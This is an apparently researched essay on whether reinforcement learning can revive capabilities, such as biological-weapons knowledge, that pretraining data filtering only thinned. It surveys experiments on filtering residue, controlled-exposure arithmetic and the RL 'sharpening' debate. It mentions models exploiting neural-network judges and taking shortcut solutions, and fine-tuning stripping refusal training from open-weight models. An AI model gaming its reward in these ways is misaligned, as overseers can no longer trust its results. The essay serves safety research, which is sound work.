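# Whether reinforcement learning can revive capabilities thinned out of pretraining data

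## What data filtering removes and what reinforcement learning adds

Developers filter pretraining data to keep a large language model from learning a hazardous subject, such as biological weapons. They remove documents on the subject from the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, but filters miss some. Developers commonly follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Reinforcement learning can turn an occasional success into a dependable one, so it might restore a capability that filtering had only made rare.

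### How a model acquires its abilities

A language model is a set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Pretraining sets most of them. The developer runs the model over an enormous corpus and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token (a word or a piece of one) slightly more probable. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained research models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. OpenAI trained its downloadable gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, according to their model card. Nobody chooses which facts the model should learn. It tends to learn any subject the corpus covers often enough, whether virology or cookery.

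Some developers add a stage called mid-training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes it as a bridge that uses the same kind of prediction as pretraining, but on narrower or better-chosen data. Next, supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example texts or answers. People or a stronger model write these examples, so they can add new information to the model.

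In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model has to produce the answers itself. The version most relevant here uses a verifiable reward, meaning that an automatic check gives 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A rule compared the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known one, and for programming problems the checker ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% when the model had a single attempt at each problem.

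### Filtering and downloadable models

Developers filter data before pretraining. In the simplest setup, a small model called a classifier scores each document by how likely it is to contain the unwanted material, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built such a filter at Anthropic for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Lowering the threshold removes more of the dangerous material but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. A developer can also reduce the amount of data on a subject without removing all of it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered the corpus and also roughly halved several biology-related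 datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

Filtering matters most to developers who publish their models' weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor what users ask, block some requests, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone who has one can train it further. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, holds up badly against further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo even safeguards designed to resist it. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines doesn't count refusals as a durable safeguard, because in a test it retrained its own downloadable Inkling models to comply with harmful requests.

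Developers filter pretraining data in the hope that the model will have no dangerous knowledge to unlock. For example, a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one even if it never refuses, as the research group EleutherAI notes in *Deep Ignorance*, its own article on the O'Brien study. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) lists stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for open models and adds that developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing weights. If filtering is weaker than it looks, some of those releases were less safe than they seemed.

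### Three ways of lacking a capability

To use a harmless example, three models might all fail to explain cricket's leg-before-wicket law for different reasons. The first model's developer removed every mention of cricket from the corpus, so the model never learned the law. The second developer's filter missed a few dozen match reports, so that model learned the law thinly. It has some of the vocabulary and perhaps gets the explanation right once in several hundred tries. The third model trained on everything ever written about cricket, and its developer later trained it to change the subject, which suppressed its knowledge but left it intact.

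A single wrong answer doesn't show whether a model's knowledge of a subject is suppressed, thin, or absent, but these cases differ in what it takes to get the capability out. Jain and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over abilities that stay in place underneath, and a little further training on a relevant task revives these suppressed abilities. If the model never learned the subject, the information has to come from somewhere else, such as new training text or a document in the prompt. Reinforcement learning might matter most when the subject was learned thinly, because the model then has something to build on but not much. Developers who filter data hope for a model that never learned the subject, but because filters make mistakes, they may get one that learned it thinly.

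The type of capability that is missing also matters. Knowing that an over in cricket has six balls is factual knowledge. Working out the revised target when rain shortens a match is a multi-step skill that requires several facts, some arithmetic and the right order of operations. Willingness, meaning whether the model answers or declines, is separate from both.

Filtering mainly removes facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge because only a small subset of documents contains it. They don't expect it to work for what they call propensities, such as toxicity or readiness to comply, because a model can show these without exact information. They offer this conjecture to explain why other teams had less success filtering toxic text. The effect on skills is harder to determine. A model learns general reasoning from the whole corpus, so removing one subject leaves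 most of that ability intact. Thinking Machines argues that a meaningful share of biology depends on particular experimental findings that a model can't simply infer, but concedes that a capable model might recover some of what a filter removed by reasoning.

Most research in this area measures factual knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology section of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The full benchmark has 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions, intended as a proxy for hazardous knowledge that leaves out the sensitive material itself. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

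### Why reinforcement learning needs a first success

DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows the mechanism plainly. The model makes 16 attempts at a question. Each attempt then gets a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If correctness is the only reward and one of the 16 attempts is correct, the average reward is 1/16, the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9, and each wrong one gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same holds for three other common or recent algorithms.

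Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model sometimes produces, because the model generates the attempts itself and the reward indicates whether each attempt was right without providing the correct answer.

How often is "sometimes"? The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then all *k* fail with probability (1−*p*)^*k*, and so

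pass@k = 1 − (1−*p*)^*k*

Suppose a weak model is asked what twenty pencils cost if twelve cost £3. If its probability *p* of finding the answer, £5, is 0.01 per attempt, its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72%. A weaker model with *p* = 0.0001 has a chance of about 1.3%, and would need roughly 6,900 attempts for even odds. In groups of 16, as DeepSeek used, the first model produces a correct answer in about one group in seven, and the second in about one in 600. Each group with a correct answer raises *p*, which makes the next such group more likely. A small difference in the starting rate can therefore determine whether training succeeds within a reasonable budget.

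Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, is easy to mismeasure. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that putting an estimated success rate into the formula gives too low a result on average, and uses a corrected estimator instead. Correct answers can also be lucky guesses, so Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They add that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution if *k* were astronomically large, so the measure is meaningful only at realistic values such as 128 or 1,024. Even a model that fails a problem 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of around 2% on it, so sampling alone often can't distinguish a model that never learned something from one that learned it thinly.

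Reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a model a task at which it never succeeds initially. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given tip. The network had ten branches of ten points each, and the model never succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning left it at zero, as did three methods that other researchers had devised for scarce rewards. The model learned the task after they mixed in an equal number of easier networks, with five branches of five points, which it could sometimes solve. Networks with only two branches did not help; the model learned to try two branches and stop.

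This puzzle was chosen partly because it requires no outside knowledge. The skill that carried over was a way of searching. It's much less clear that anything similar happens with facts. Practice on easy cricket questions might teach a model to reason more carefully about cricket, but it won't teach it who won a particular match in 1932.

### The worry as an argument

The case against relying on filtering runs as follows:

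1. Filters leave residue, meaning material on the subject that they missed and that the model still trains on.
2. Reinforcement learning amplifies rare successes into frequent ones.
3. The residue may be enough to give a filtered model rare successes.
4. So filtering may fail: reinforcement learning may restore the capability that the developer meant to prevent.

Audits of filters help test the claim about residue. The classifier that Chen and colleagues used scored 0.94 on F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged; a perfect score is 1. But a language model had written the test documents, and real ones may differ. One sign that they do is that adding a second check, by a classifier that scored 0.96, stopped the filter from lowering the model's hazardous knowledge at all. The chosen filter reduced accuracy on WMDP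 questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Blind guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing.

Residue may not explain all of that remainder. Some of it may come from ordinary biology that the filter was supposed to keep, and some from the way the questions are written. O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio.

Researchers test for amplification by comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on one attempt and on many. DeepSeek reported a large gain, but its model started at 15.6%, so the skill was far from rare before training. Yue and colleagues argue that current methods only amplify skills a model already has. If they are wrong and reinforcement learning can build new skills, the concern grows, because reviving a capability would depend less on traces that filtering left behind. However, amplification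 requires a reliable way to check answers, which is easy to arrange for arithmetic and much harder for practical laboratory work. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge in its reasoning training because models learn to exploit such judges.

The least certain step is whether what remains after filtering is enough for reinforcement learning to revive the capability. Only someone who controls the corpus can test this properly, by pretraining several models on different, known amounts of a subject and then giving each the same reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues did this in a toy arithmetic setting, where exposure of about 1% was enough.

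Testing the conclusion requires applying the same reinforcement learning to a filtered model and to an unfiltered but otherwise identical one. Without that comparison, a higher score could reflect general improvement that any model would have shown. A more common experiment is to fine-tune the filtered model on text about the missing subject, and O'Brien and colleagues' models resist some retraining of that kind. But such text supplies what the filter removed. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check adds no text, so it can build only on the model's general abilities and whatever knowledge of the subject survived filtering. A filter that fails against fine-tuning could therefore still work against reinforcement learning.

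## Arithmetic problems with controlled exposure

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct public test of whether reinforcement learning can build on a subject that pretraining barely covered. They generated all of their training text, so they could control how much of it dealt with each subject. This limited them to very small models and to "subjects" that are only arithmetic puzzles about zoos and schools.

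### Zoo problems and school problems

Zhang and colleagues adapted a generator from *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that can make school-level arithmetic problems as hard as a researcher wants. The generator starts with a graph of quantities, in which arrows run from each quantity to the ones that depend on it. A template then puts the graph into words. For example, a graph might contain the number 3, its double, and the sum of the two. With the zoo template, the problem might be to find the number of animals in a zoo with 3 lions and twice as many elephants. With the school template, it might be to find the number of schools in a town with 3 elementary schools and twice as many high schools. The answer is 9 either way. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it needs, which is two in this example and 20 for the hardest problems in the experiments.

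The problems leave some relations unstated. For example, the zoo problem does not include the fact that the total number of animals means lions plus elephants. A model therefore has to learn a little about each setting as well as the arithmetic.

The models had 100 million weights, about one-seventieth as many as those O'Brien and colleagues trained. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of worked problems. The models were then trained on about 200,000 further problems with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used.

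A program split each solution into steps and compared them with the original graph. To count as a success, a solution had to include every quantity, with the right value and the right inputs, and reach the right final answer. A solution that reached 9 by multiplying 3 by 3, without working out the number of elephants, would fail. All the pass@128 figures use this standard, so at least one of the 128 attempts had to be right at every step. The precaution was worthwhile, because *Reproduction logbook*, an audit of the published figures and files, lists a shortcut rate of 46% on the hardest problems when training rewarded only the final answer.

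### How much exposure was enough

In the main experiment, zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations filled all or most of the pretraining text. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of it, depending on the model, and were always the simplest kind, with two operations. The public release of the trained models, Interplay-LM-Reasoning's *Interplay-LM Context Pretrain 2*, also lists the 0.1%, 1% and 10% mixtures.

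Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning. Half the problems were about zoos and half about schools, and each required 2 to 20 operations. This stage supplied roughly 100,000 school problems, most of them harder than any school problem in pretraining, but no worked solutions.

The models with 0% or 0.1% exposure did not learn to solve school problems. Those with 1% or more did, and their pass@128 on them rose by up to 60 percentage points. Because each non-zero level was ten times the one before, the threshold could be anywhere between 0.1% and 1%.

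At 0.1% exposure, the model probably earned nearly all of its reward on the zoo half of its problems, so it had almost no successes on the school half to learn from. Its average reward stayed between roughly 0.32 and 0.42 throughout training, around half the reward in another run that used only zoo problems (about 0.68 to 0.76). At 1% exposure, the average reward climbed from around 0.4 to around 0.6.

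It's a little surprising that the model with 0.1% exposure failed so completely, because its reinforcement learning included easier, two-operation school problems like those in pretraining. Prakash and Buvanesh found that easier puzzles helped their model learn to solve a puzzle it had never solved. Either the 0.1% model rarely solved even the two-operation problems, or solving them didn't help with longer ones.

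Exposure in pretraining was not enough by itself, either. Zhang and colleagues took the model with 1% exposure and varied the share of school problems in reinforcement learning. When that share was 0% or 1%, performance on them hardly improved. At 10%, or about 20,000 problems, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little. So the 1% result depends on reinforcement learning with many school problems and an automatic check on every attempt.

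### Problems longer than any in pretraining

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied difficulty instead of setting. They pretrained a model on equal parts of zoo, school and film-festival problems, all with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the model could solve nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained copies of this model with reinforcement learning on different ranges of difficulty.

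On problems of the length that pretraining had covered, the copies improved at a single attempt but not at 128. Pass@128 was already close to 100%, so it had little room to rise. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length by up to 42 points. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations produced no improvement, and the average reward stayed at zero throughout.

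Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only at its "edge of competence", where tasks are difficult but not out of reach. They think this explains why other researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates skills.

The problems at that edge, with 11 to 14 operations, were not very far out of reach. Their average reward began at about 0.2, so roughly one attempt in five earned a reward. On a subject it had learned thinly, a model might succeed only once in several thousand attempts. The difficulty experiment compares a starting success rate of about one in five with one of practically zero, so it provides little evidence about rates in between.

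Another set of models differed in how much of their pretraining consisted of the longer problems, those with 8 to 10 operations. All of them then had the same reinforcement learning on 11 to 14 operations. The gains in pass@128, in percentage points, were:

| Share of longer problems in pretraining | Gain on 11 to 14 operations | Gain on 15 to 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29.0 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 29.2 | 10.4 |
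| 20% | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| 33.3% | 45.3 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 42.0 | 25.8 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the 20% model had the largest relative gain on the hardest problems. They infer that reinforcement learning helps most when earlier exposure was partial, enough to explore from but with room to improve. The table supports this only loosely, because the 50% model gained more points on the hardest problems, and the 20% model gained the least of all five on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The earlier pass@128 results support the inference better, since pass@128 rose on problems the model could sometimes solve and didn't change on problems it had mastered.

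### Why 1% is not a general threshold

Two other models with 0.1% exposure did improve, so these results don't show that 0.1% exposure is safe and 1% isn't.

In one example from the table above, longer problems made up only 0.1% of the model's pretraining, yet reinforcement learning raised its pass@128 by 29 points on even longer problems. Long problems are mostly sequences of shorter ones, and the model had already trained on billions of tokens of shorter problems in the same three settings.

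The other model had 0.1% exposure to school problems, the same share that failed in the main experiment, but its school problems had 2 to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues found substantial improvement on school problems even when the reinforcement learning included none. The model's success rates on these problems were mostly above 40% both before and after reinforcement learning, so pretraining had already taught it a good deal from that 0.1%.

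The share of scarce material needed therefore depends on what that material contains and on how much the model learns from the rest of the corpus. If the same is true of ordinary text, measuring how much material a filter misses won't be enough to tell whether reinforcement learning could build on it.

### Share or absolute amount

It is also unclear whether the percentages count tokens or problems, because the appendix only lists each mixture beside a budget of 10 billion tokens. If they count tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens of school problems and 0.1% is 10 million. No problem was longer than 2,048 tokens, so 10 million tokens would be at least about 4,900 problems, and probably many more, since two-operation problems are short. The model that failed would then have trained on thousands of examples.

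If the percentages count problems, the token amounts are smaller. For example, if a two-operation school problem takes a fifth as many tokens as the average zoo problem, 1% of the problems would be about 20 million tokens.

A bigger difficulty is that every model trained on the same total amount of data, so when the share of school problems rose tenfold, their absolute amount did too. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

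For a larger corpus, predictions based on a subject's share of the text can be the opposite of those based on its number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on 550 billion tokens, so a subject that made up 0.1% of their corpus would have 550 million tokens. Reinforcement learning failed at that share in the arithmetic experiment, but 550 million is more than five times the 100 million tokens that were enough.

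The share of school problems in the corpus might matter because other text competes for the model's limited capacity and can overwrite what it learned from rare examples. Each update in Zhang and colleagues' pretraining used about half a million tokens, so at a 0.1% share it would include only about 500 tokens about schools, perhaps a few problems. But the total number of examples might matter more, because every example changes the weights a little and a larger model has more room to keep what it learns. To test this, researchers could put the same 100 million tokens of school problems into corpora of 10 billion and 100 billion tokens and repeat the reinforcement learning.

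In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) answer part of this question using chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, fine-tuned them on example reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. All the pretraining text was chess, so they varied its amount but not its share. Models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and performed better after it. The rate of improvement rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in pretraining tokens. A language model with 1 billion weights showed a similar pattern after pretraining on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

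So the amount matters when the share is fixed. This doesn't establish whether a given amount works as well when surrounded by a thousand times as much unrelated text. In the chess results, the benefit of pretraining grew gradually, which makes a sharp threshold look less universal. On hard chess puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that were nearly absent beforehand, though Shen and colleagues found that it also reinforced some wrong moves.

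### Why a small difference in skill can matter so much

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, describe pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in equations. Their simplified learner makes *T* two-way decisions in a row. In reinforcement learning it gets a reward only if every decision is right. If each is right with probability *P*, then

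chance of a reward = *P*^*T*

With twelve decisions, a learner that guesses (*P* = 0.5) earns a reward about once in 4,096 tries. At *P* = 0.7 it earns one about once in 72 tries, and at *P* = 0.9 more than once in four. The learner therefore barely improves for a long time, then improves rapidly. In the equations, the speed of learning contains the factor *P*^(*T*−1). For a task with eight decisions, raising *P* from 0.5 to 0.6 makes that factor about 3.6 times larger.

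Patel and colleagues also modelled a task that combines eight separate skills and measured how long reinforcement learning took to reach 99% of the best possible performance. The time fell exponentially as the learner's initial proficiency rose, so equal increases in initial proficiency shortened training by the same factor.

The slow start also appeared in a real language model, OLMo-2 1B, on school-level maths problems. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward initially stayed near zero; it improved sooner when some supervised fine-tuning came first. Zhang and colleagues report that, for the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on their hardest problems.

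This suggests that the model with 0.1% exposure may instead have failed because training ended, after about 200 updates, while it was still in its slow period. It might have learned school problems eventually. If so, the 1% threshold depends partly on the training budget, and a longer run would lower it.

I would not push the analogy very far, a sceptic might reply, because the simplified learner can always guess.

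A learner that gets half its decisions right before any training will eventually earn a reward. A language model, however, has to write out a whole solution, and its chance of getting every step right can start so low that no practical amount of training would produce a first success. The run on problems with 17 to 20 operations, where the reward stayed at zero, seems closer to this second case.

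The equations also limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. The learner represents each problem only through features it learned in pretraining, and reinforcement learning can't add what those features miss. The lowest achievable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Thin pretraining would then reduce the best achievable performance as well as slow the start of learning. But Patel and colleagues build this limit in by freezing the features after pretraining, whereas developers usually let later training change them. Their learner is also a single-layer network whose decisions don't depend on one another, unlike the steps of a real solution.

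*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* is another mathematical analysis that traces the success of later training to pretraining. In its framework, diverse and well-balanced data gives a model hidden abilities that only later training reveals. Filtering deliberately unbalances the data on one subject, so the model should have fewer hidden abilities in that subject.

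### From arithmetic to facts

The main reason for caution about the 1% figure is that zoo and school problems share the same underlying logic. A model that has mastered zoo problems can already do the arithmetic in a school problem, but it lacks the vocabulary and the unstated rules about which schools count towards a total. Two-operation examples can teach both. Zhang and colleagues compared the structure of correct school solutions with that of zoo solutions and found that the models mostly reproduced patterns from zoo problems when solving problems with up to ten operations. New structures became more common in longer problems.

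Facts don't carry over like this, so in a subject that consists largely of separate facts, a model might learn far less from 1% exposure than it did here, leaving reinforcement learning less to build on. A subject that relies mostly on general reasoning would be more like the school problems.

The models with no exposure were probably worse off than a filtered language model would be. Their entire vocabulary was 2,200 tokens built from the synthetic problems, and some of the tokens for school terms may never have appeared in their pretraining. Ordinary text, such as dictionaries and news stories, would usually still contain a filtered subject's vocabulary, so a model trained on it might need less exposure to the subject.

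The conditions were also unusually good for reinforcement learning, because the generator had the correct value of every intermediate step and could check solutions perfectly without extra work.

Nobody appears to have repeated the exposure experiment independently. *Reproduction logbook* upholds the 1% finding, but only by checking the published figures and released files, without training any models. It rejects another claim in the paper, that rewarding sound reasoning improves performance as well as reducing shortcuts. In the released results for the hardest problems, shortcuts became rarer, but pass@128 fell from 42.8% to 3.1% under one such reward and to 0.7% under another.

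## Mathematics models and whether reinforcement learning creates skills

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, researchers who work with ordinary language models rarely know exactly what the models trained on. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, so that it gives correct answers it could already produce more often, or can also create skills the model lacked. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

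### Base models that catch up

The best-known case for sharpening comes from Yue and colleagues. They compared models before reinforcement learning, called base models, with the same models after it. For mathematics they mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, plus a Llama model from Meta with 8 billion. The tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on most tests and up to 1,024 on the hardest.

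With one attempt per problem, the trained models were well ahead, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Another trained model started nearly 30% ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and still finished behind. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming tests, which helps confirm the result because a wrong program almost never passes every test case by luck.

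Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model solved. One base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a batch of about fifty programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those 20.

They attribute this to the vast number of possible texts. An attempt unlike anything pretraining made probable is nearly always nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps reinforcing what was already fairly probable. Programs that play Go can learn from scratch partly because they choose among far fewer options.

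By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model however many attempts both had, presumably because the solutions contained methods new to it.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found sharpening on a smaller scale. It isolated 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model answered wrongly by default and correctly after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. Much of the improvement from short training came from better formatting, although longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

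### What many attempts can and cannot show

Training can improve a model's results with one attempt per problem but worsen them with many. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain that this can happen when training pushes the model's success rates on different problems towards 0% or 100%. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%. With one attempt at each, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves the first but has only a 12% chance of solving the second.

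So a crossing doesn't mean training made the model less useful. A model that gets one of 128 answers right is little help to a user who can't tell which one it is. For misuse, the gain on a single attempt could matter more than the loss over many attempts.

The losses were also fairly small. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves and tested it on two sets of problems that the training hadn't used. The figures are the percentage of problems solved:

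| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The clearest loss is about five points, on Omni-MATH after the longest training. Three of the five other algorithms in the study finished very slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts. The evidence that reinforcement learning shrinks the range of problems a model can solve is therefore weaker than the evidence that it barely extends that range. Single-attempt accuracy more than doubled on both tests, while the 256-attempt figures hardly rose.

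Few of the base models' rare successes seem to have been lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues checked the 25 GSM8K problems that one base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found that it had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. But they leave open the possibility that a model would surpass its base model with much longer training, and the curves don't rule it out.

### Which part of the corpus wins

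Alibaba hasn't disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code that it used to pretrain the Qwen models, so nobody outside can check what reinforcement learning is amplifying in them. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by pretraining its own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on public data. The mixtures included up to three large collections of worked problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code in two different formats, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in prose, so the researchers could tell from an answer's style which collection the model was imitating.

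Reinforcement learning on school problems made the models settle on a single style, usually within one pass through the training problems. Accuracy rose most when this happened. In the main example, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of training, much as Yue and colleagues would predict.

Training sometimes made a model settle on a style that had not been its most common at the start. One small model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but training moved it to the TinyGSM style. An otherwise similar model with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in its corpus settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style, even though its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start, and it ended up worse. A larger model settled on prose, which had been its rarest style.

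This is mildly worrying for a filtered model, because it means reinforcement learning can make a minority pattern dominant. But the minority patterns here came from collections of up to 14 million problems, far more than a decent filter would miss. They were also different ways of answering the same questions, so the models could always earn a reward another way.

The amount of relevant pretraining data also mattered. Zhao and colleagues included TinyGSM one, two, four or eight times in the corpus, and the model with the most repetitions gained the most from reinforcement learning. They also trained the larger models with reinforcement learning on school problems only, then tested them on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Models whose corpus included OpenMathInstruct2, which partly imitates competition problems, gained about 10 points, while the two models without it gained 4 to 5.

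### Longer training and unfamiliar puzzles

Those who believe reinforcement learning creates new skills have argued that such experiments were too short, or used subjects in which the base model was already strong. The usual counterexample is NVIDIA's ProRL models, which have 1.5 billion weights and were trained with unusually long reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles at which the starting model did badly.

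*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL with its starting model problem by problem, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. Both the starting model and the second version of ProRL solved 2,388 problems, while ProRL alone solved 48 and the starting model alone solved 175. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version of ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

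Long training did add something. Of the 48 new problems, 39 were outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle the first version of ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. These gains were much smaller than the gains in reliability, perhaps partly because the starting model had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. OLMo-2, a 1-billion-weight model, gained 83 problems and lost 104. But Wu and colleagues gave it only 256 attempts per problem, and some of the 83 may be problems that its base model would have solved with a few thousand.

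In the same study, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning started from the same base model and used the same problem set. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%), but the model trained with supervised fine-tuning solved more with 256 (66.9% versus 55.2%).

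The most striking evidence for new skills comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). *RL Grokking Recipe* adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The paper turns the game into a programming task with new notation and new puzzles, so no pretraining corpus could have contained the solutions. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights failed in all 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. The researchers then trained the model in two stages, first giving partial credit for programs that passed some of the test cases and later requiring a perfect program. Its success rate stayed below 1% for a long time before it abruptly learned to solve the whole family.

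It's hard to describe that as merely making an existing answer more frequent. Zero successes in 128 attempts could hide a very low true success rate, but ordinary reinforcement learning didn't find a usable success either. But the result depends on a checker that can recognise a partly correct answer. Test cases do this easily for programs, whereas Sun and colleagues note that grading intermediate steps in mathematics takes a lot of resources. The puzzles also required reasoning about a small set of rules without a store of outside facts, as did the star-shaped networks that Prakash and Buvanesh used.

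Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a milder kind of novelty in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 25 from 2, 3 and 5 as (2 + 3) × 5. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and arrange the operations in patterns new to them. The models seem to have reused solutions to smaller parts of a puzzle, though some lopsided arrangements stayed difficult.

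### How better steps could add up to a new skill

Wang and colleagues suggest how a process that only amplifies could produce something new. Like Patel and colleagues, they treat the steps of a task as independent, so the chance of a complete solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right.

Adding up a bill with six prices takes five additions. A model that gets each addition right 30% of the time gets the total right with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If practice on single additions raises 30% to 70%, the chance of a correct total rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%, even though the model never practised on a whole bill.

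Rewarding single steps also avoids the slow start that Patel and colleagues described, because the model often gets a single step right.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues invented four small systems of rules. In one, letters stand for numbers, so combining C with B gives D. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single-step problems and tested them on problems with two to five steps. After training, the models could reliably solve 22.6% of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. The researchers define "reliably" as a success rate of at least one in eight, and the average on the newly solvable problems was about 60%. But the Llama and Gemma models got noticeably worse at some single steps they had previously mastered.

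Whether this counts as a new skill depends partly on the definition. In the bill example, the untrained model has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, in which case Wang and colleagues would classify the skill as missing. With 1,024 attempts, the same model has a 92% chance of at least one correct total, and by Yue and colleagues' standard it already had the skill. The two sides would expect the same results from such a model but describe them differently. They disagree about substance only when the untrained model's chance of success is too low to detect in any practical number of attempts.

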